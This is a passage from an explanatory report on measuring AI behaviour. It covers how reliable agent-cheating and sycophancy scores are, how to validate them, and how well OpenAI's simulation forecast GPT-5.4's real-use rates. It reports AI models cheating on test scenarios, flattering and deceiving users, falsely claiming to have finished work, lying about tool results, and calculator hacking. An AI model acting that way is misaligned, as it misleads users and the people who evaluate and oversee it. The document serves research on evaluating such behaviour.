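| Twice the judges | 25 | 2 | 4 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.76 |

The last three designs all need 200 responses, but adding runs helps least. With the original 25 items and one judge, even unlimited runs would raise the reliability only to 0.76. The figure for two judges assumes that each judge labels a separate set of runs. If both label the same responses, and the remaining variation comes entirely from the agent, a second judge raises the reliability only to 0.71, but this requires no extra agent runs. Combining changes works better than making any one of them, and 50 items with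 two judges and four runs would give at least 0.81.

This reliability applies to comparisons between models on the same test. A judge that is equally harsh on every model, or a set of items that tempts every model, changes the percentages but not the ranking. A claim such as "this agent cheats 4% of the time" therefore has to allow for these shared shifts. If the variance in how tempting items are on average is 75, and the variance in judges' overall harshness is 9, the original design has a further error variance of 75/25 + 9/1 = 12. Its reliability for absolute rates is then 25/49 = 0.51.

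Differences in how harshly judges mark can cause a large part of the variation in scores. In Sunkavalli's essay study, they accounted for 16.7% of the variation in marks, second only to differences between the essays.

### How reliability statistics can mislead

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three statistics that seem to offer a quick reliability figure without hand-labelled responses or a second judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, and 180 of its replies were usable.

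The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to rank responses in the same way. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so the low value for Claude doesn't show that it judged poorly.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the responses differ in quality. When Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% in simulations and varied only the spread in response quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate had almost the same KR-20, about 0.45, because the second scored a more varied set of responses.

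The other two statistics concern decisions to pass or fail a response. The dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68 for the correct verdicts, depending on the pass mark, although their accuracy was 100% by definition. At a pass mark of five points, Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.78 for the correct verdicts and 0.81 for Claude's. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in which points were sampled as error. That makes sense for estimating whether a response would pass on a different checklist, but not for measuring how often the judge is right.

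Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on correct labels, to see what a perfect judge would get. A scorer with no correct labels can reword the judge's instructions several times and measure how much the verdicts change, though three versions are too few for a precise estimate. Zhu's numbers come from one judge and 13 usable questions, and a realistic marking scheme would probably produce more errors. The argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because using a single judge and set of instructions gives no information about how much judges vary.

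The spread of the models affects a leaderboard's reliability in the same way. The example above had a reliability of 0.68 with a variance of 25 between models. If a buyer considers only the leading models, and the variance between them is 4, the same test's reliability drops to 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25. A scorer can therefore report high reliability for a list that includes much weaker models and still be unable to separate the best ones.

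### Would the grade or rank change?

Grades make small differences look large. Suppose that a buyer's guide gives an A to agents that cheat less than 5% of the time. If π is the chance that an agent earns an A on any one test, two independent tests give different grades with probability

2π(1 − π)

For an agent with a true rate of 4.1% and a standard error of 1.7 points, π is about 0.70 and the chance of a different grade on a second test is 42%. If the second test reuses the same scenarios, the standard error is closer to 0.6 points and the chance falls to about 13%. More testing reduces the number of agents close enough to a boundary to be affected, but an agent whose true rate is exactly at the 5% boundary has a 50% chance of getting a different grade, however small the standard error.

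Ranks can be just as fragile. Gray Swan puts GPT-6.2 Astra first with a score of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol scores 1.1%. If Astra cheated in one more of its five runs of a scenario with only one variant, its overall score would rise by 0.8 points, putting it behind Sol. The leaderboard separates good models from bad ones far more reliably. No plausible retest would put Astra behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

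Reliability can also be used to estimate roughly how much a ranking would change on a retest with new items and judges. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs of models that swap places is arccos(reliability)/π, where π is now the usual 3.14 and arccos is in radians.

| Reliability | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 26% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

To find a range of plausible ranks, a scorer can draw 25 scenarios at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on that set. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often each model comes first, second and so on. This method works poorly for a model that cheated in just one scenario, since more than a third of the random sets will leave that scenario out.

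A scorer should also allow for the number of comparisons. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and even if all the models were equally honest, about 9 or 10 pairs would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level. Sunkavalli allowed for this when testing whether correcting for harshness would reorder a leaderboard of judges. With 66 pairs, a reversal had to reach 0.107 on the agreement scale to count as real, and the largest was 0.029.

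### Do errors multiply?

An agent test has several stages, and each can introduce errors. Caban proposes that the validity of the whole test is at most the product of three numbers:

*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ describes how closely the tasks match the construct, *V*₂ how closely simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ how well the judge agrees with an independent standard. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the product is 42%, so looking only at the weakest stage (70%) would overestimate how much signal remains.

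Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and it is best used as a warning. Multiplying the three numbers assumes that failures at each stage are independent. Caban argues that the true figure may be even lower when models from one company write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, since they may share blind spots. It is also unclear what the product means, because *V*₁ compares two distributions of tasks while *V*₂ and *V*₃ are agreement statistics. Errors can also offset each other, for example if the simulated users provoke too much deception and the judge misses some of it. A result of 0.42 therefore does not mean that 42% of a score is correct.

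Applying the model is also difficult. Caban tried it on five set-ups of four well-known agent tests and could not calculate *V*₃ for any of them. Three of the tests score results with a single fixed rule, so they have no second rater. The fourth relies partly on a language model as grader, and nobody has published a comparison between that grader and people. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share may be lower in the field as a whole.

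Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare behaviours. Two judges that each flag a random 2% of responses will agree on 96% of them, because both pass nearly everything. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, will be about zero.

### How much reliability each use needs

Caban suggests a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores of safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a model or has met a legal requirement. These are sensible starting points, but they apply only to agreement between raters. Judges could reach an alpha of 0.95 on a five-item test, and the score would still be little evidence of how the model would behave on other items.

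For the score as a whole, the necessary precision depends on how close the decision is.

| Use | What the scorer should show |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether a behaviour occurs at all | A few confirmed cases. High reliability is unnecessary |
| Saying that one model is better than another | A paired interval for the gap that excludes zero, allowing for the number of comparisons |
| Giving a grade or a pass | A score at least 1.6 standard errors inside the boundary, so that an agent whose true rate equals its score has about a 5% chance of crossing it on a retest |
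| Saying that a failure is rare | An upper limit below the rate that the user can tolerate. For 0.1%, this takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure |
| Reporting a trend | The same items, judge and software on both dates, and an interval for the change |

By these rules, Claude Opus 5.5's interval of 1.2% to 7.8% would satisfy a buyer who can accept cheating in 10% of runs on tasks like Gray Swan's, but not one whose limit is 5%, even though the published score is below 5%. The second buyer could ask for more scenarios or test the agent on their own company's tasks.

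## Comparing the score with other measures

A sycophancy score can be the same on every repetition and still measure something other than sycophancy, such as how a model handles one answer format. If the score does measure sycophancy, it should correlate with other tests of sycophancy (convergent evidence) and correlate less with tests of different behaviours (discriminant evidence). Convergent evidence is weak on its own, because a test that tracks general ability will correlate with almost any other test.

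### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table that combines both kinds of evidence. The tester measures at least two attributes by at least two methods and correlates every measure with every other. A high correlation means that models that score high on one measure also tend to score high on the other.

Suppose a scorer measures sycophancy and deception in many models, using multiple-choice questions and conversations rated by a judge. The results below are invented.

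| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Deception, multiple choice | Sycophancy, conversations | Deception, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Deception, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.85) | | |
| Sycophancy, conversations | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Deception, conversations | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The other cells fall into three pairs:

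- 0.60 and 0.50 compare the same behaviour across the two methods. Both are well above zero, so there is convergent evidence for both behaviours.
- 0.25 and 0.20 compare different behaviours across different methods. They should be lower than 0.60 and 0.50, and they are.
- 0.55 and 0.45 compare different behaviours within one method. These should be lower too. Sycophancy passes, because 0.60 is higher than both. Deception fails, because the multiple-choice deception score correlates more with multiple-choice sycophancy (0.55) than with deception in conversation (0.50).

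Flattery and deception correlate at about 0.5 when measured by the same method and about 0.2 when measured by different methods, so much of the apparent link between them comes from the method. A scorer who had only the multiple-choice results could easily conclude that flattering models are also deceptive.

Unreliable measures cannot correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing. The highest correlation to expect is

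ceiling = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For sycophancy this is √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.85, so the observed 0.60 is about 71% of the ceiling.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the matrix to language models that play users with assigned personalities. Two measures of the same personality facet correlated positively in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests also passed both discriminant comparisons. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often failed the discriminant ones. Psychologists usually treat those two as parts of a single trait, openness, which may be why they were hard to separate.

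The methods in a matrix need to be really different. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an early use of the matrix on language models, compared two personality questionnaires. It counted a trait as distinct if the questionnaires' correlation on that trait exceeded their correlations on other traits by more than 0.40 on average. But in both questionnaires the model rates statements about itself, so the results could agree perfectly and still misrepresent how the model behaves.

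### Do questionnaire answers match behaviour?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values that psychologists use with people. They then had each model do related tasks: write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users whose requests were otherwise identical, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

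The questionnaires correlated with one another much as theory predicts, with correlations of 0.47 between sexism and racism, 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need protection), and −0.37 between fairness and hostile sexism. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

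The letter task measures sexism by counting stereotyped words, and its list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Changing "his work" to "her work" therefore raises the count, so two letters that differ only in their pronouns can look sexist. This flaw may explain some of the mismatch for sexism, but the racism task, which does not use the word list, also produced a negative correlation.

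Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used both questionnaires and behaviour to measure ten values and five personality traits in eight open-weight models. Each model answered a long and a short questionnaire on the values, and a long and a short one on the traits. To measure behaviour, the researchers took 104 real queries, each with five prewritten replies, and calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. Ratings from 681 people had already linked the replies to particular values and traits.

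| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Unlike the other correlations in this section, these measure how similarly two methods rank a single model's attributes, averaged over the eight models. The correlations vary widely between models. On the short personality questionnaire, the correlation was 0.90 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model and −0.80 for the larger Gemma 3, although a ranking of only five traits can change a lot by chance.

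Song and colleagues also found that the replies and the questionnaires are related in people, since participants' questionnaire results predicted which replies they would identify with. For the models, the wording of the questions seems to be part of the problem. Items in human questionnaires make it obvious which trait they concern, and when the researchers disguised this, the models' answers became less consistent. The probability of a prewritten reply is still only a stand-in for what a model would write freely.

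Both studies leave open the possibility that human traits don't suit language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about chatbot behaviours, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. The answers formed five stable groups, with internal consistency of at least 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

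Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language model judges rated all of them on the same five attributes, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Attribute | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
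| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles and disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The people's ratings were not very reliable, but they were reliable enough to allow maximum correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the attribute, far above the observed mean of 0.09. The questionnaire failed most clearly on guardedness, because people rated it more reliably than any other attribute and the questionnaire scores still did not correlate with their ratings. Verbosity is a partial exception, since its correlation reached 71% of the maximum, although the confidence interval includes zero.

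For responsiveness, the questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against the judges might therefore consider it validated. The difference between the correlations is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, with no correction for other tests), so the comparison needs repeating. The difference could mean that language models share an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share.

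The three studies are good evidence against using a model's answers about itself as a behaviour score. High internal consistency does not change this, since Contreras's questionnaire had it and still failed. The methods of human psychometrics transfer to language models better than its questionnaires do, and all three studies used those methods to find the problem.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

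A scorer can instead have observers rate the model's behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a rating scale for conversations with no right answer, such as those about relationships or moral dilemmas. In the first three studies, each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements.

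Study 1 had 291 participants and 30 statements, which the researchers drew from dictionaries and earlier research. They used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and found three groups. They dropped the statements about sincerity because these did not relate consistently to the rest, so the scale measures something narrower than the everyday word means.

Study 2 had 291 new participants. This time the researchers instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. The final scale has eight statements in three parts: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A"). The flattering chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations higher overall than the challenging ones, a very large difference. The difference was 2.17 for uncritical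 agreement, 1.85 for obsequiousness and only 0.46 for excitement.

Study 3 repeated this with 295 people and different conversations. The overall difference was 1.57 standard deviations. A model with three related parts fitted the ratings much better than a model with one. One measure of fit narrowly missed its usual cutoff until the researchers accounted for two statements having similar meanings.

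In Study 4, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini rated all 838 conversations. Their ratings separated the two kinds of chatbot by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations. Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do, but the excitement ratings suggest otherwise. On the five-point scale, people rated the flattering chatbots about 0.4 points higher for excitement than the other kind, while the language models rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. For uncritical agreement, the gap was 1.2 to 1.8 points for people and 2.2 to 2.6 for the models. Halo, which also affected the essay judges, may explain why the models' gaps were larger.

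Rehani and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of chatbot "discriminant validity". The difference is useful evidence that the scale detects a large, deliberate change in behaviour, but Campbell and Fiske used the term for telling one attribute from another. The correlations are weaker evidence of that. In Studies 2 and 3, the excitement part of the scale correlated at 0.45 with how empathetic the chatbot seemed, but at only 0.26 to 0.37 with the other two parts. That part may therefore measure warmth more than sycophancy. People also trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited. A developer could lower the total score by making a chatbot seem less excited, so anyone who uses the scale should report the three parts separately.

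The scale also counts agreement as sycophantic whether or not the user deserves it. Its ratings come from bystanders, who may notice flattery more readily than the person being flattered. The four studies did not compare the scale with other sycophancy tests, such as ELEPHANT. Running both on the same models would provide convergent evidence.

### Is a safety score only measuring capability?

Behaviour scores are more likely to measure capability by accident than any other attribute. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes earlier research which found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. One is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the earlier researchers called "safetywashing".

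The basic check is to correlate the safety score with a capability score. If two safety scores agree with each other, the scorer can also ask how much agreement remains among equally capable models. With *r*₁₂ as the correlation between the two safety scores, and *r*₁c and *r*₂c as their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

*r*₁₂ with capability removed = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁c × *r*₂c) / √((1 − *r*₁c²)(1 − *r*₂c²))

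Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.50 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.02, so capability could account for nearly all of the agreement between them.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured the models' capability with MMLU and GPQA. They found that the correlation between benchmark scores and capability depended on how the benchmark was scored. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, while accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at 0.16.

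R-Judge's official score, F1, has another weakness. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

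After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found the strongest agreement (0.72) between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result is convergent evidence for that behaviour but, as the researchers point out, not for safety in general.

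It is sometimes appropriate for a safety score to correlate with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might reasonably count as less safe than GPT-2, because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. If the claim is about how much harm a model could do, the score should partly measure capability, and adjusting for capability would hide a real risk. The adjustment makes sense when the claim is about how a model tends to act.

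The right adjustment also depends on the question. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between scores on a knowledge test and the success rate of attacks. Removing each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation to −0.03, so models were no easier to attack in languages where their knowledge was weaker than those averages would predict. But this adjustment also removed the overall differences between models, so the result cannot show whether more capable models are safer.

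### Do several safety scores share one attribute?

A scorer who averages several benchmarks into a safety index implies that they have something in common. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested this kind of assumption on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but those meant to measure the same safety concept did not do so consistently. The researchers say that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so they do not blame the inconsistency on poorly constructed benchmarks.

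Factor models estimate how many attributes lie behind a set of scores. In the simplest version, with one factor, a model's score on benchmark *i* is

score on *i* = loading of *i* × factor + error

A factor is an unobserved quantity that differs between models, and a benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. Researchers add factors until another one would explain little more of the variation in scores.

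Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained 77% of the variation in eight safety benchmarks across 134 models, compared with 47% for a single factor. One factor is strictness of refusal, with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive refusal, at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form another factor, which has a correlation of 0.01 with strictness. An average of HarmBench and TruthfulQA would therefore combine two nearly unrelated things, and a model that scored well only on HarmBench could get the same average as one that scored well only on TruthfulQA.

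Other studies have found a single factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports one dominant dimension across different kinds of harm in a multilingual jailbreak test, and *Pressure Reveals Character* reports a general factor behind 37 alignment behaviours. These results do not necessarily conflict with the three factors. Models that refuse one kind of harmful request may well tend to refuse others, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that several refusal tests group together. Using the same format or judge across tests can also create a common factor, just as the shared method raised the correlations in the invented matrix. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the same behaviours with a different method.

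Even a strong factor can be hard to interpret. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten capability benchmarks, and presents this as strong evidence of a general capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspects that such factors mostly reflect model size. A standard analysis of 4,395 models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, and model size predicted almost half of the differences between models on that factor.

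Kearns then built a model that includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared mostly because of the curve. Including size improved the balance between fit and simplicity.

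Kearns used no safety tests, but the same problem applies to behaviour scores. Before naming a factor "alignment", researchers should check whether model size, release date or developer predicts it equally well, and whether it still appears under different statistical assumptions.

### Three accounts of what validity is

Theorists disagree about whether passing every comparison described so far would be enough to show that a sycophancy score measures sycophancy.

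In Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations. A theory might predict that sycophancy increases when users state an opinion, and that it correlates with agreeableness but hardly at all with mathematical skill. Scores that fit these predictions support both the test and the theory. The argument-based account of Messick and Kane requires evidence for each inference that leads from responses to a decision. The causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues set out in 2004, is the most demanding. It requires that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

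Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the nomological account suits language models best. The causal account requires researchers to show that a model has an attribute such as reasoning inside it, not just that the model behaves as if it did. Research into models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop speaking of measurement until researchers find more mechanisms, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

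Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account gives little help in working out what a construct is. It also covers so much, including the ethics of using a test, that it is hard to say where validity is established. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need support from a nomological network.

Borsboom objects that networks in psychology are too loose to pick out a single construct, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that researchers can give one language model far more tests than any person would take, and so can build much richer networks. If a causal structure exists, it should produce the predicted correlations, so checking them is necessary even on Borsboom's view.

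The nomological account is weakest when a prediction fails, because either the test or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, since benchmark design is still immature. That makes sense for tests of reasoning, where psychologists have a well-supported theory of human abilities to start from. Nobody has a comparable theory of sycophancy or deception in language models, so a failed prediction about either might just as well mean that the theory is wrong.

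Freiesleben writes about capability research, and allows that the argument-based account will offer more once attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores. Those implications already matter for third-party behaviour scores, because buyers and regulators act on these scores. A scorer can use Kane's chain for the whole argument and a network for any step that depends on a construct. Scorers can also meet some of the causal account's demands. When Rehani and colleagues changed the chatbots' instructions, the scores changed too. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it does not locate sycophancy inside the model.

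### Are models a population of test takers?

Most of these methods were designed for large samples of people, and comparisons between models often involve only about 20 of them. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),  standard error of *z* = 1 / √(*n* − 3)

and then convert the ends of the interval back. For *r* = 0.6 and 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. The two tests could have little in common or be nearly interchangeable. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on each side would take around 160 models.

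By this formula, Jung and colleagues' correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism across 17 models has an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.78. The intervals for their other two correlations between questionnaires also include zero, so the agreement with theory is weaker evidence than it appears.

Wang and colleagues found that a correlation between AgentHarm safety and accuracy on R-Judge's safe records disappeared when they included more models. The correlation was −0.64 in their first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

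The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. If 20 models from nine developers were only as informative as nine independent ones, the interval for *r* = 0.6 would widen to about −0.11 to 0.90. For the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, the formula gives an interval of about 0.39 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead and got 0.17 to 0.97.

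Testing thousands of models does not fully solve this. Kearns describes a study that began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, largely because many were redundant. Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only models that do well in internal tests. The models on the market also change quickly, so a factor found in one year's models may not appear in the next year's.

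Some researchers create a larger sample by giving one model many personas and treating each as a test taker. The results may depend on which personas they choose. Song and colleagues found that demographic personas shifted models' questionnaire answers in realistic ways but did not produce the same shifts in the likelihood of their replies.

These objections weaken claims about language models in general more than claims about particular ones. In Wang and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe and was among the worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. The choice of benchmark therefore matters to a buyer choosing among those 18 models, even if the results don't generalise to others. To support a broader claim, a scorer should recalculate the correlation with each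 developer left out in turn and report how much it changes. Wang and colleagues did this and got correlations from −0.22 to 0.39, compared with 0.02 when no developer was left out.

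## Testing whether the score predicts behaviour in real use

Two sycophancy tests can agree with each other and still be poor measures of how much a model flatters its users. Checking whether a score predicts this requires comparing it with an outside criterion. For most behaviour scores, the natural criterion is how often the model shows the behaviour in real use.

A concurrent study compares the scores of models already on the market with their present behaviour. It is fairly quick and may be enough for a buyer choosing among those models. Claims about future models need predictive evidence, which means the scorer commits to a forecast before a model is released and then counts how often the behaviour occurs. The order matters because a scorer who already knows the outcomes can adjust the test to fit them, even unintentionally.

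Evidence of either kind is scarce. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of deception, cheating and related properties in systems available up to mid-2025. They gave none a high rating for external validity, meaning how well the findings carry over to real use.

### Choosing a criterion

The most convenient measure of real use often doesn't capture the behaviour that the score is supposed to predict. For example, a company could count customer complaints, but customers complain only about failures they notice, and many don't notice flattery or don't mind it. A model that deceives customers skilfully might even get fewer complaints than one that does it clumsily. To measure flattery or deception, the company would do better to sample conversations at random and have trained people label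 them.

The scorer also has to choose whether to report a rate per reply or per user, because a behaviour that is rare per reply can still affect a fair share of users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished work in 259 of every 100,000 replies. If such failures are independent, someone who receives 100 replies has a 23% chance of getting at least one.

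The criterion should be independent of the score, so the labellers should not know how each model scored. Using the same judge for the test and the real conversations also weakens this independence. A judge that mistakes politeness for flattery will do so in both places, so part of the agreement between the two flattery rates will come from this shared error.

### Forecasting the behaviour of GPT-5.4

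Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI, so their study does not validate any third-party score, but it is an unusually direct test of whether anyone can predict a model's behaviour in use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model judge checked these replies for 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content or lying about the results of a web search. After the release, the same judge checked the new model's real replies.

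The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The analyses of the three older models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts after the release, on 20 April 2026, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

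Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. (They compared handcrafted tests with real use only for signs of evaluation awareness, not for the accuracy of forecasts.)

Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of prohibited content. Over three successive releases, 13 of the 27 rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test could not show a change.

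A test of difficult prompts is also a poor guide to absolute rates. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the Challenging Prompts for harassment but produced harassing content in only 0.063% of real replies. To convert the test results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line through the results of only three earlier models. The resulting forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, compared with 12.0 from the simulation and an actual rate of 11.4.

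The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds of content. The difference in average accuracy was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes. The difference was not significant when they used the forecasts registered before release (*p* = 0.13).

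Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average accuracy was slightly worse on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Assuming no change worked well because many rates hardly moved. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer for 8 of those 11 behaviours, and for only 3 of the other 9.

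The table gives six of the 20 results, as cases per 100,000 replies. The ratio error is the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low.

| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 | Ratio error, simulation | Ratio error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
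| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

### Three ways to score a forecast

**Ratio error.** If *f* is the forecast and *q* the actual rate,

ratio error = the larger of *f*/*q* and *q*/*f*

This treats a forecast of 2 against an outcome of 4 as equal in error to a forecast of 100 against an outcome of 200. The ratio has no finite value when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count and one to every total. Over the 20 published forecasts for GPT-5.4, the median ratio error works out at about 1.5 for both the simulation and the assumption of no change. The simulation was within a factor of two for 15 behaviours, and the assumption of no change for 13.

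Forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and model. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcomes. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the outcomes, compared with 0.88 for the previous model's rates. Buyers, however, need to know which model shows a particular behaviour least. To support that comparison, a scorer should calculate the correlation across models separately for each behaviour, but four models from one developer are too few for this.

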